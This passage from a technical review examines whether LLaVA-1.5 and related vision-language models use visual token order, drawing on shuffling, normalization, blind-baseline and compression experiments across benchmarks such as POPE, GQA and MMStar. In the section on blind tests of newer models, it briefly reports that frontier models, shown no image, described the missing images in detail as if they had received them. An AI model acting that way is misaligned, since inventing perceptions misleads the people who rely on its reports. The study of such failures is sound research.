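Visual tokens could still have unusually long keys if their vectors point in directions that the learned matrices stretch more than others. The published lengths describe only the vectors that enter the language model, so testing this would require measuring the queries and keys themselves.

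Even without normalization, longer keys wouldn't weaken RoPE, because RoPE rotates the whole key and its effect on the score grows with the key's length. In the earlier example with four tokens, moving $a$ from the first slot to the third raised its score from $-1.98$ to $1.08$. If the key of $a$ were 40 times longer, the same move would raise the score from about $-79$ to about $43$. If the model then learned to divide the scores by 40, both the scores and their sensitivity to position would return to their original values.

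Vicuna doesn't add position embeddings to its tokens, so Qi and colleagues' comparison of the size of the visual tokens with the size of "positional embeddings" doesn't apply to it. They describe, roughly, a problem that arises when a model adds a position embedding to a much longer vector, where the embedding can have little effect.

### Little attention to the picture

The remaining part of the argument concerns the low attention weights, whatever their cause. Let $\alpha_s$ be the attention weight of visual token $s$ and $A_s$ its score. For a small change in the angle $\phi$, the derivation gives

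$$\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial \phi} = \alpha_s\left(\frac{\partial A_s}{\partial \phi} - \sum_u \alpha_u \frac{\partial A_u}{\partial \phi}\right).$$

Because of the factor $\alpha_s$, a token with a small weight can gain or lose only a little attention when its position changes. However, the change relative to the token's own weight doesn't have this factor. The ratio between the weights of two patches $a$ and $b$ is $e^{A_a - A_b}$, which doesn't depend on how much attention the picture gets in total. If a new position raises the score of $a$ by 1, its weight relative to $b$ grows by a factor of 2.7, whether the picture gets 90 percent or 5 percent of the attention.

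RoPE can therefore still influence which patches the question tokens draw on. A low total share weakens everything the question tokens take from the picture, including which objects it shows. Since LLaVA-1.5 still recognizes objects well, the low share can't explain why information about position in particular would be lost.

Attention maps also suggest that RoPE has a visible effect on long sequences of visual tokens. Li and colleagues trained models on the LLaVA-1.5 design, with SigLIP as the encoder and newer language models. In the ordinary version, the text tokens attended mostly to the bottom of the picture, regardless of where the relevant object was. The bottom rows come last in raster order, so they are closest to the question, and Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to RoPE's tendency to favour nearby tokens. If they are right, the position signal in these models was strong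 enough to draw attention away from relevant objects elsewhere in the picture.

### Long vectors turn slowly

Length does matter in another part of the layer. The layer normalizes a copy of the vector for its computation, but it adds the result to the original:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + F\big(\text{Norm}(h^{(l)})\big).$$

The same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. Li and colleagues express this as an angle. If the addition has length $C$ and makes an angle $\psi$ with the vector $h$, it turns $h$ by an angle $\theta$ with

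$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\psi}{\|h\| + C\cos\psi}.$$

For example, adding a vector of length 1 at a right angle turns a text token of length 1.08 by about 43 degrees, but a visual token of length 40 by only 1.4 degrees. Li and colleagues call this "representational inertia". They found that visual tokens changed direction more slowly than text tokens from one layer to the next, and that the gap was especially large in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL.

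The slow turning of visual tokens could make LLaVA-1.5 less sensitive to shuffling, although Li and colleagues don't apply this idea to token order. In the four-token example, order stopped mattering if the visual tokens kept their original values. Visual tokens that are long vectors may therefore reduce the effect of the causal mask within the picture.

RoPE would still affect attention from the question to the picture even if the image tokens barely changed direction from layer to layer. In every layer, the language model computes the keys from the normalized tokens and rotates them by position.

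It's also uncertain how much of the slow turning is caused by length. The formula assumes that additions have the same size and angle for all tokens in a layer. In Ovis 2.5, a model that builds its visual tokens from a learned table of visual "words", visual tokens have an average length of 64.00 and text tokens 1.38, yet the two kinds change at nearly the same rate. In LLaVA, the linear probes in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* recovered patch positions much better from the language model's middle layers than from its first layers, so the visual tokens evidently gain position information between those layers, even if they turn slowly.

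### Retraining with shorter tokens

Qi and colleagues tested their explanation by retraining LLaVA-1.5 with visual tokens scaled to the average vector length of text tokens, 0.83. They kept the original data and the two training stages. Another version also used vectors from CLIP's layers 12, 16, 20 and 24, because the middle layers may preserve more spatial detail than the last ones.

2DS, the benchmark of coloured shapes, was designed for this comparison. Its images form five groups of 100, and all images in a group show the same shapes in different places. Each image comes with six questions, which identify objects by colour, shape or both. Half of the questions are about absolute position, such as what colour is at the bottom of the image, and half are about one object's position relative to another.

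| Question type | LLaVA-1.5 | Normalized | Normalized, with middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, absolute | 79.60 | 88.00 | 87.80 |
| Shape, absolute | 78.60 | 79.00 | 82.20 |
| Colour and shape, absolute | 70.80 | 71.80 | 80.20 |
| Colour, relative | 37.00 | 42.40 | 47.20 |
| Shape, relative | 34.40 | 32.80 | 40.80 |
| Colour and shape, relative | 39.40 | 41.80 | 50.60 |
| All questions | 56.63 | 59.30 | 64.80 |

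Normalization alone raises the total by 2.67 points, and more than half of that comes from the absolute questions about colour. The relative questions, on which the original model was weakest, gain only 2.1 points on average, and those that identify objects by shape lose 1.6. With 500 questions of each type, changes of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

The version with middle layers improves much more, by 7.1 points on absolute questions and 9.3 on relative ones. But these layers give the language model more position information inside the tokens, so the larger gain suggests that LLaVA-1.5 lacks detailed position information from its encoder, which is a different problem from a suppressed RoPE signal. The two effects are hard to separate because no version has the middle layers without normalization.

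Even the best scores on relative questions are close to 50 percent or lower. A model could get 50 percent on yes-or-no questions by guessing, so either many of these questions have more than two possible answers or the models have learned very little about relative position.

On CV-Bench 2D, normalization raised the score from 56.59 to 59.91, but with middle layers added, the score was only 58.69. Qi and colleagues link the gain mainly to questions about spatial relations, but they report only the total score, which also includes counting questions. GQA rose from 61.46 to 62.04 with normalization and to 62.52 with middle layers added. POPE stayed at 87.30 with normalization and rose to 87.70 with middle layers added.

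Normalization can raise scores without improving the model's use of position. Li and colleagues also normalized visual tokens, by adding a normalization layer after the projector. In a model built on Llama-3.2-3B, this raised the average over nine benchmarks from 59.01 to 62.04. The largest gain, from 45.19 to 53.21, was on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. MMLU is text only, so the positions of visual tokens can't explain that gain. Training on images seems to have damaged the language model less when the visual tokens had smaller norms.

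With Qwen2.5-7B as the language model, the same change lowered MMStar from 50.34 to 48.08. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the start of training. To match the text tokens, the new layer has to multiply the visual tokens by only about 0.01, which also shrinks the error signal that reaches the projector. When they enlarged that signal, MMStar rose to 50.58, slightly above the original score. Normalization thus changes how well the projector learns, which is another reason a higher score may not mean that RoPE has started to work.

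Qi and colleagues also measured how evenly the text tokens spread their attention over the visual tokens. They used normalized entropy, which is 1 when every visual token gets the same weight and lower when a few get most of it. On 2DS it was 0.76 for the original model, 0.90 for the normalized one and 0.72 for the version with middle layers. They interpret the higher value as a sign that the normalized model explores more positions to extract spatial information. But a model that ignored position completely would also have equal weights, so entropy can't show whether a model uses position.

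A more direct test would be to shuffle the tokens of the normalized model. If long tokens make the language model use order less, the normalized model should lose more from shuffling than the original, especially on 2DS. The version with middle layers should lose less than the normalized one, since Qi and colleagues suspect that the middle-layer version relies more on the encoder's spatial detail. They don't report this test, although it would require no further training. The retraining experiment alone shows that normalization helps LLaVA-1.5 somewhat, but not that it makes the language model more sensitive to order.

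### Training with a random pattern

In *Random Wins All*, Fan, Ai and colleagues (2026) rearranged the visual tokens during training as well as testing. They trained LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT) with the visual tokens in a random pattern in every layer of the language model, but kept the text tokens in order.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 | With random pattern | LLaVA-1.6 | With random pattern |
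|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.0 | 62.3 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| POPE | 86.1 | 87.4 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| VQAv2 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 81.8 | 82.1 |
| TextVQA (reading text in pictures) | 58.2 | 58.6 | 64.9 | 65.2 |
| SEED-Bench (picture questions) | 66.1 | 66.9 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| MME (perception part, in points) | 1511 | 1578 | 1519 | 1593 |

The random pattern matched or slightly improved every score. The improvements have no error bars, but scores would probably have fallen if raster order were essential for learning these tasks.

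This is a much weaker disturbance than shuffling at test time. In Qi and Lee's experiments, each visual token took the position number of its new slot, whereas Fan and colleagues kept the position encodings aligned with the tokens' positions. If that means each patch kept its original number, the new pattern affected only the causal mask.

The language model may also have been able to learn the shuffling pattern. In their method for vision networks, Fan and colleagues generate a random pattern once and apply it to every picture. They don't state that they did the same for LLaVA, but they present the LLaVA runs as an application of the method. If the pattern was fixed, the shuffled sequence contained as much information about layout as raster order does.

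They also tested image classifiers with a new random pattern for every picture. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.9 to 74.3 percent for DeiT-S, and by 4.2 and 6.3 points for two other networks. In these networks, the pattern divides the patches into groups that exchange information only among themselves or merge into single tokens, so we can't infer a language model's losses from theirs. But *Pts3D-LLM* also found lower scores when the token order changed at every forward pass. Both results fit the idea that a stable arrangement helps learning, even if it is arbitrary.

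Shuffling may produce LLaVA's small gains by changing which patches the causal mask lets each patch attend to. In raster order, a patch can't attend to any patch below it. If each layer uses a different random order, a patch that can't attend to another in one layer will almost certainly be able to in a later one. Information could then flow between any two patches in both directions. Fan and colleagues don't test this explanation on LLaVA.

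### New position codes

Several research groups have replaced the position numbers of the visual tokens, assuming that the language model uses them. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* numbers the tokens in rings around the centre to address a concern that RoPE weakens the connection between distant tokens and so contributes to descriptions of objects that aren't there. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the visual tokens in LLaVA-style models a two-dimensional version of RoPE and reports better results on several spatial benchmarks. *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch*, a controlled study of LLaVA variants, attributes their spatial weakness partly to one-dimensional numbering and partly to CLIP-style encoders.

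Other designs try to reduce the influence of position. *MouSi* (2024) treats separate position numbers for every visual token as redundant because the encoder has already added position information. One of its schemes gives all visual tokens of a picture the same position. *Circle-RoPE* rearranges the positions so that no region of the picture counts as closer to a word just because of its place in the sequence. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the disagreement behind these designs, which is whether distances between words and patches help the model connect a phrase with a region or bias it in irrelevant ways. Words have no row or column, so any distance between a word and a patch is partly arbitrary.

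The gains from two-dimensional RoPE are evidence against a strict bag-of-tokens view, because none of these changes should affect the answers of a language model that ignores position numbers. But a model trained with a better position code may learn to use it more, so the gains don't show how much LLaVA-1.5 uses its ordinary one.

Removing position encoding from some layers would test its importance more directly. In *VectraYX-Vision-1B*, Santillana (2026) trained three variants of a small model for reading security screenshots. One had RoPE in every layer, and the other two used different arrangements. The variant with RoPE in every layer read only one more of nine kinds of information correctly than the others did. Santillana leaves the question open because all three variants did very badly and differed in other ways that may have affected the result.

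### Reversing the position numbers

Besides reversing the token order, as described earlier, *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* reversed the position numbers within each row, without moving the tokens or retraining the models. If the language model inferred left and right from these numbers, many answers should have switched. On CV-Bench questions that the models had answered correctly for both a picture and its mirror image, 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the answers changed in the two Qwen2.5-VL models, 2.0 percent in Qwen3-VL-4B and 2.5 percent in InternVL3-2B.

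The test is weak for Qwen2.5-VL because the model uses only the slowest RoPE rotations for the column number, so reversing the column numbers in a picture 36 tokens wide changed no angle by more than 0.0062 radians. InternVL3-2B is more informative and closer to LLaVA, because it numbers its tokens in a single sequence and uses all the RoPE frequencies. Its angles changed by 0.32 radians on average, but nearly all its answers stayed the same.

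Reversing the column positions inside the vision encoder had a much larger effect. Although the pixels were unchanged, the models gave the same answer as for the mirrored picture on 84 to 93 percent of the left-right questions. Part of this effect is general disruption, because shifting the encoder's column positions by half the picture's width also switched most answers. Still, the contrast suggests that these models get left and right mainly from the encoder.

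The experimenters then removed the column information from the encoder. In the two Qwen2.5-VL models and InternVL3-2B, accuracy on left-right questions fell to between 48.0 and 50.1 percent, no better than guessing. The tokens still arrived in raster order with their usual position numbers, so the language model could have worked out left and right from the sequence. It apparently had not learned to, perhaps because the encoder had always supplied the information during training.

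A weak effect of order remained. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered only 47 questions correctly for both the original and the mirrored picture, and InternVL3-2B only 44. Reversing the token order and the position numbers together changed about 30 percent of these answers. With so few questions, the true share could be anywhere from about 18 to 44 percent. The effect may come from the weaker ordering signal that Cui and colleagues found in the language model's middle layers.

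These results may not apply fully to LLaVA-1.5, whose CLIP encoder wasn't trained together with the language model and whose visual tokens seem to encode position less exactly. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* cites a sharp loss for LLaVA-1.5 on a synthetic benchmark, which suggests that token order matters more in this model. The cited work also applied extra RoPE rotations to the visual tokens' keys and measured the tokens' lengths, so it appears to be a later version of Qi and colleagues' paper. If the loss is as large as the description suggests, LLaVA-1.5's language model uses token order on questions that offer few other clues, even when the visual tokens have their usual length.

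## How much of the score survives without the image?

If language priors explain the shuffling results, LLaVA-1.5 should also lose few points when it receives no picture. The blind baseline tests this by measuring how many points the picture adds, which is roughly the most that shuffling could remove.

### Ways to withhold a picture

The simplest way to test a model without the image is to delete the visual tokens and leave the question unchanged, but this doesn't work for every model. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced the MMStar benchmark, used a plain grey picture for CogVLM-Chat and GeminiPro-Vision because they didn't work correctly without an image. Other options are a black picture, random noise or a picture from a different question.

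These methods can give very different scores. If a model is shown a grey picture and asked whether it contains a dog, "no" is a reasonable answer, and a model that always answered "no" would score 50 percent on POPE. A wrong picture can push the score below what the model would get by guessing from the question alone. For example, a model asked about the colour of a car may name the colour of a car in the wrong picture, when the question alone would have suggested a likelier answer.

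Refusals can affect the score without the image even more. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) tested GPT-4o on pairs of pictures with opposite correct answers, where it had to reply "A" or "B". GPT-4o scored 65.6 percent with the real pictures, exactly 50 percent with grey pictures, and zero with no picture and no hint, because none of its replies in that last condition had the required format. The pictures therefore contributed either 15.6 or 65.6 points, depending on the baseline. *SAW-Bench* (2026) uses an answer extractor that picks a random option when a reply matches none of them, so it scores a refusal as a random guess.

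The prompt also affects the score. Without pictures, the language model Qwen1.5-72B scored 21.4 percent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, and 42.4 percent when the prompt included two worked examples. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that models did markedly worse when told the picture was missing and they should guess than when given only the question.

The score without images also depends on which model is tested. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 64.1 percent without pictures, while Vicuna, before any training on pictures, scored 58.9 percent. *NaturalBench* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on half of a benchmark's questions without their pictures, then tested it on the other half. In this stricter test, the model can also learn which answers the benchmark favours.

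The best baseline for the shuffling experiments would be LLaVA-1.5 run without its visual tokens on the same questions, with the same prompt and scoring. Neither Qi nor Lee published this baseline, so the blind scores below come from other studies.

### The share that survives shuffling

The picture's contribution is the original score minus the blind score. The share of it that survives shuffling is

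$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{\text{shuffled} - \text{blind}}{\text{original} - \text{blind}} .$$

A share of 1 means that shuffling does not lower the score, and a share of 0 means that the model scores the same with the shuffled picture as with no picture. The share is negative if shuffling lowers the score more than removing the picture does.

On POPE, Lan measured a blind score of 50 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. With the scores of Qi and colleagues, this gives

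$$\frac{87.1 - 50}{87.3 - 50} = \frac{37.1}{37.3} \approx 99.5\% .$$

Lan's score with images was 94 percent, compared with 87.3 in the other study, so the two studies must have differed in their questions or their scoring. The difference probably matters little for the baseline, because any constant answer scores 50 percent.

LLaVA-1.5 seems to have no published blind score on VQAv2. The nearest comes from *Making the V in VQA Matter*, in which Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on the questions alone. It scored 43.01 percent on the validation questions. LLaVA-1.5 scores 35.19 points above that baseline and keeps 34.34 of them after shuffling, so the surviving share is 97.6 percent. LLaVA-1.5 has a far larger language model and might guess better, but its blind score would have to exceed 69.7 percent for the surviving share to fall below 90 percent.

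The share for GQA is less certain because there seems to be no comparable blind score for LLaVA-1.5 or a similar model. The table shows the share for three assumed blind scores.

| Benchmark | Blind score | Picture's contribution | Lost to shuffling | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 50 (LLaVA-1.5) | 37.3 | 0.2 | 99.5% |
| VQAv2 | 43.01 (question-only network) | 35.19 | 0.85 | 97.6% |
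| GQA | 30 (assumed) | 31.36 | 2.74 | 91.3% |
| GQA | 40 (assumed) | 21.36 | 2.74 | 87.2% |
| GQA | 50 (assumed) | 11.36 | 2.74 | 75.9% |

### Where language priors could be the explanation

Language priors can explain why shuffling has so little effect only on benchmarks where the model scores almost as well without the image. On POPE, removing the image lowers LLaVA-1.5's score by 37 points and shuffling lowers it by 0.2, so the model must be using some information from the shuffled tokens. The same is true of VQAv2, unless LLaVA-1.5 guesses much better without the image than the question-only network does.

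Several of the benchmarks that Lee and colleagues used are different. The table combines their scores for LLaVA-1.5 with blind scores from *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*

| Benchmark | Blind | Original | Shuffled | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 19.6 | 34.20 | 33.33 | 94% |
| ScienceQA | 64.1 | 65.59 | 65.44 | 90% |
| AI2D | 48.7 | 53.34 | 52.69 | 86% |
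| MathVista | 20.3 | 24.70 | 21.20 | 20% |

On ScienceQA, LLaVA-1.5 scores only 1.5 points higher with the image than without it. Shuffling the image tokens could hardly have lowered the score much, even if the language model relies on their order, so the result is almost no evidence about whether it does. AI2D has the same problem to a lesser degree.

On MathVista, LLaVA-1.5's blind score is also close to its original score. The model answers about 44 more of the 1,000 questions correctly with the image than without it, and shuffling the image tokens reduces its correct answers by 35. This 3.5-point loss is small next to the losses of newer models, but it may be most of what LLaVA-1.5 gained from the figures.

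These shares are rough because the two studies scored the models differently. With pictures, LLaVA-1.5 scored 68.7 on ScienceQA in one study and 65.59 in the other, a difference twice as large as the picture's estimated contribution. Sampling error makes the shares even less certain. If one MathVista answer in ten switched between right and wrong after shuffling, the loss would have a standard error of about one point, and the surviving share could be anything from zero to about two thirds.

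The formula also treats the question and the picture as separate sources of points, although a model can combine them. If it sees a kitchen, it can guess that there's an oven, even if the oven is hard to make out. A blind baseline can't detect this kind of guess, because the model needs the picture to know that the scene is a kitchen. Lan tested for such guesses by altering POPE pictures that contained the object asked about. LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" to 97 percent of the originals, 87 percent when the object's pixels were blacked out, and 71 percent when a black box covered the object and its immediate surroundings.

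Lan replaced the object with an unrelated one in 117 pictures that passed a manual check. LLaVA-1.5 still reported the original object in 63 percent of them. Much of its success on POPE may therefore come from recognizing the scene and guessing what belongs in it. Shuffling would do little harm to such guesses, since a model can recognize a kitchen from a cooker and a sink in any order. Language priors may help explain the POPE result after all, but only in combination with the picture.

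### Pictures generated from captions

Lee and colleagues used a baseline picture that contains more information than a blank one but less than the original. LLaVA-OneVision wrote a caption for each picture in MMVP and MathVista, and the image generator SDXL-Lightning drew a new picture from the caption alone. The new picture usually keeps the general subject but loses most details that the caption left out. For example, a bar chart is still recognizable as a chart, but its numbers and shapes are distorted.

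The table shows the scores with the original picture and with the generated one. It also includes Meteor, a model of similar size whose training also included charts and mathematics. The last column shows how often each model answered "1" to MathVista questions that had no answer options.

| Model | MMVP | MathVista | Answered "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 34.7 → 20.7 | 24.7 → 22.9 | 81% |
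| LLaVA-NeXT | 36.7 → 16.7 | 32.0 → 27.7 | 50% |
| Meteor | 51.3 → 35.3 | 52.1 → 31.4 | 9.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60.7 → 37.3 | 61.8 → 37.0 | 12% |

LLaVA-1.5 lost 14 points on MMVP but only 1.8 on MathVista, although the generated pictures were closer to the originals on MMVP, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.84 compared with 0.61 on MathVista. LLaVA-1.5 evidently gets some of the details that MMVP asks about from the picture. Its MathVista score depended little on the picture to begin with. Lee and colleagues found that many of the MathVista questions it answered correctly asked for the smallest value in a figure, where "1" is a good guess.

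LLaVA-OneVision lost 24.8 points on MathVista, so most of its advantage over LLaVA-1.5 depends on details in the figures. It still scored 37 percent, about twice the 17.9 percent that random choice achieves. We can't attribute all of that score to language priors, because the model's own captions may have carried useful information into the new pictures.

LLaVA-NeXT scored 27.7 on MathVista with an inaccurate generated picture whose tokens were in raster order, but only 21.7 with the correct picture's tokens shuffled. Shuffling can therefore harm LLaVA-NeXT more than replacing the figure with a false one. LLaVA-OneVision showed the opposite pattern, scoring 37.0 with the generated pictures and 53.5 with the shuffled tokens. The LLaVA-NeXT result supports the earlier suggestion that an unfamiliar token order disrupts some models in ways beyond the loss of layout.

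### How VQAv2 and MMStar discourage guessing

VQAv2 exists because the answers in the first version of the dataset were easy to guess. Goyal and colleagues note that "tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of the questions that began "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" gave 87 percent accuracy. People wrote the questions while looking at the pictures, so they mostly asked about things that were there.

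To balance the dataset, Goyal and colleagues showed workers a question, its answer and 24 pictures similar to the original. The workers chose a picture for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other people then answered the question for the new picture. If the original shows a man playing tennis, the new one might show a man playing baseball. A blind model receives only the question, so it gives the same answer for both pictures and must get at least one wrong.

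The balancing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable picture for 22 percent of the questions, often because the object was too small or the alternative answer was too rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9 percent of the pairs, the most common answer was the same for both pictures. The question-only network scored 48.21 percent on the old dataset and 43.01 on the new one, while always answering "yes" scored 24.04. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) notes that the training and test questions still shared many of the same biases, so a model could benefit from learning them.

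MMStar screens questions instead of balancing them. Its developers started with 22,401 questions from six benchmarks and gave them to eight language models without the pictures. They discarded every question that more than two of the eight answered correctly, which left 11,607. Three experts then selected 1,500 that required the picture and covered a range of skills and difficulty levels.

The developers report that language models score close to random choice (24.6 percent) on the final set, as evidence that the screening worked. This is partly circular for the eight models used in the screening. Each scored below 24.6 percent, as expected when the screening removes questions they guessed correctly, although refusals also lowered some scores. Vicuna-7B is better evidence because it wasn't used in the screening, and it scored 24.7 percent.

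In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) later tested MMStar with three newer vision-language models. On 20.2 percent of the questions, the models' average accuracy was the same with and without the picture. Most of this is coincidence, because the figure was still 17.0 percent when the researchers randomly reassigned the results without the picture to other questions. On more than half of the questions with no gain, all three models were wrong both with the picture and without it. All three were right both times on only 26 of the 1,500 questions.

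The excess of 3.2 points was largest in mathematics and science, where general knowledge is most likely to help. Most MMStar questions therefore seem to require the picture, which makes it harder to attribute LLaVA-1.5's small shuffling loss on the benchmark to language priors. But the model scored only about ten points above guessing before its image tokens were shuffled.

### Removing part of the picture

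Lan's experiments with incomplete pictures let us compare shuffling with actual loss of visual information. Deleting a random 75 percent of the visual tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5's POPE accuracy by only about 3 percent, so roughly 93 percent of the picture's contribution survived. This may be partly because CLIP had already spread information between patches, so the remaining tokens contained traces of the deleted ones.

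Lan therefore also damaged the pictures before CLIP encoded them. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE, on MME, and on A-OKVQA, whose questions often require general knowledge as well as the picture.

| Picture | POPE | A-OKVQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 94% | 77% | 80% |
| Half blacked out | 87% | 69% | 73% |
| Three quarters blacked out | 76% | 65% | 69% |
| Mixed with 75% noise | 72% | 64% | 72% |
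| None | 50% | 38% | 50% |

Lan concludes that the models use the picture, but that their accuracy falls less than the damage would suggest. The losses are proportionally larger when measured against the picture's contribution, which is how much a model's score with the image exceeds its blind score. With three quarters of the picture black, LLaVA-1.5 keeps 81 percent of its original POPE score but only 59 percent of the picture's contribution. It keeps 69 percent of that contribution on A-OKVQA and 63 percent on MME.

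Shuffling the image tokens preserved 99.5 percent of the image's contribution to the POPE score, while blacking out half of the image preserved 84 percent. These figures come from two studies with different original scores, but the gap is too wide for that to explain. Most of what LLaVA-1.5 needs to detect objects is in the contents of the tokens rather than their order.

### Blind tests of newer models

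Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average. They often described the missing images in detail, as if they had received them.

These percentages are the blind score divided by the original score, with nothing subtracted for guessing. By this measure, LLaVA-1.5 would keep 57 percent of its POPE accuracy (50/87.3) just by guessing, even though the questions give no hint of the answers. A text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on questions about chest X-rays is more convincing evidence. It had three billion parameters and saw no images, yet it outperformed both the leading vision-language models and radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark. The wording of those questions must therefore contain strong clues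 to the answers.

Other benchmarks depend heavily on the picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared five commercial models with and without pictures. On average, the picture added only 1.2 percentage points on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, but 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. GPT-5.5 contributed little to these averages because it gave empty replies to 79 percent of the questions without pictures. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models lost 34 to 61 points without the picture on a benchmark whose designers had tried to control for clues in the wording.

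Some studies count the questions that models can answer without the image, which gives more alarming results. *DatBench* (2026) tested 27 models this way and classed over 70 percent of its general questions as answerable. Such counts depend on how many models have to be right. If one correct answer is enough, five models guessing at random among four options would make 76 percent of the questions look answerable.

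One model's blind score is also a poor estimate of another's. In Lan's tests on A-OKVQA, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 51 percent without pictures and 90 percent with them, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 38 and 77 percent. The pictures added 39 points for each model, so the newer model's 13-point lead was the same with or without them.

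## How many of the questions need layout?

LLaVA-1.5 needs the picture to do well on POPE and VQAv2, but it may not need the picture's layout. How much the layout matters depends on the questions in the benchmarks.

### What different questions require

The table lists a real question of each common type and whether the language model could answer it if it received only a short description of each patch, such as "brown fur" or "white ceramic rim", with no positions attached.

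| Type | Example | Would the heap be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | "Is there a snowboard in the image?" (POPE) | Yes |
| Attribute | "What color are her eyes?" (VQA) | Usually, because the colour and the object appear in the same patches |
| Count | "How many slices of pizza are there?" (VQA) | Partly, because two patches of cheese could come from one slice or two |
| Relation between objects | "Is the bowl to the right of the green apple?" (GQA) | No |
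| Reading text | "How much is Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer?" (a screenshot of a web page) | Only if a single patch contains the whole price |
| Reading a chart | "What is the difference in value between Lamb and Corn?" (ChartQA) | No, unless a single patch contains both the name and the value |

LLaVA's real tokens also contain some information about position and surroundings, so the table shows what information is needed to answer the questions, not how well LLaVA-1.5 can answer them with shuffled tokens.

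The type of a question is only a rough guide to whether it needs layout. In GQA, "What color is the fruit on the right side, red or green?" asks about an attribute, and "Is there any milk in the bowl to the left of the apple?" asks about presence, but both require the model to know where objects are. GQA classifies "What is the girl wearing?" as a relation question, yet an unordered set of image tokens showing a girl and a blue dress would usually be enough to answer it.

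Every question in POPE asks whether an object is present. LLaVA's score on it drops by 0.2 points after shuffling, which is about what we would expect even from a model that relied heavily on token order for spatial questions.

GQA is more mixed. About two fifths of the questions in its usual test set are labelled "relation", and another two fifths are labelled "attribute". If the relation questions accounted for the whole loss of 2.74 points, accuracy on them would have fallen by six or seven points. Some questions don't need the picture. Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) found in *Cambrian-1* that models without visual input scored nearly 40 points above random guessing on GQA.

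Tong and colleagues trained models with 23 different vision encoders and compared their scores on common benchmarks. They concluded that most benchmarks don't properly measure visual abilities, and that the few that do have too few questions, so they built CV-Bench. Its two-dimensional part, CV-Bench 2D, uses two collections of annotated photographs, COCO and ADE20K, and has 650 questions about the relative position of two objects and 788 about the number of objects.

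For a position question, a program selects a picture with two different kinds of object and asks where one is relative to the other. If there are several objects of the same kind, a box marks the one in question. For a counting question, the wrong options are close to the right answer, so a picture with four chairs might have the options 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Some counting questions have zero as the right answer, which makes them similar to POPE's. Tong and colleagues checked every question by hand.

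About 45 percent of the questions in CV-Bench 2D are directly about layout, a far larger share than in most general benchmarks. Scores with shuffled image tokens for each type of question would be the most direct evidence of how much layout matters, but neither Qi and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report them.

### One token per picture

In the compression test described earlier, Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with fewer, averaged visual tokens, and the worst loss was 8.5 percent.

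If the averaging follows the picture's grid, the version with 16 tokens still receives a four-by-four map in raster order, each token covering a square of 84 by 84 pixels. That would be enough to answer many questions about left and right. Only the version with a single token has no token order to use.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *LLaVA-Mini* while developing a faster version of LLaVA-1.5. Their model, LLaVA-Mini, also passes one visual token to the language model, but it first transfers information from the picture to the question. In this step, which they call pre-fusion, four extra transformer layers process all 576 visual tokens together with the question, and only their outputs for the question's tokens go on to the language model.

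The table compares LLaVA-Mini with and without pre-fusion. It also includes two other systems from the paper's comparison that pass very few visual tokens to the language model.

| Model | Visual tokens | VQAv2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 | 78.5 | 62.0 | 85.9 |
| LLaVA-Mini without pre-fusion | 64 | 75.3 | 56.7 | – |
| LLaVA-Mini without pre-fusion | 1 | 72.4 | 54.2 | – |
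| VoCo-LLaMA | 1 | 72.3 | 57.0 | 81.4 |
| MQT-LLaVA | 2 | 61.0 | 50.8 | 74.5 |
| LLaVA-Mini | 1 | 77.6 | 60.9 | 84.4 |

With a single token and no pre-fusion, the model loses 7.8 points on GQA, similar to the largest loss Qi and colleagues found. Pre-fusion recovers 6.7 of those points.

The full LLaVA-Mini is therefore not evidence that one vector per picture is enough. By the time the question tokens reach the language model, they already contain information from all 576 visual tokens, which may include layout. In one example, LLaVA-Mini correctly read a price of $299 from a screenshot, while LLaVA-1.5 answered $199. LLaVA-Mini could have read the price during pre-fusion, before compressing the picture to one token.

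Compression also lowers scores much more than shuffling does. Shuffling all 576 tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by 0.85 points on VQAv2 and 2.74 on GQA, while compressing them to a single token without pre-fusion lowered it by 6.1 and 7.8. Some of the detail that shuffled tokens retain and a single token loses evidently helps on these benchmarks, though much of it probably has nothing to do with layout. MQT-LLaVA scores 11.4 points lower than LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, which has no questions about where objects are, so strong compression must also lose some information about which objects are present.

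### Layout inside a single vector

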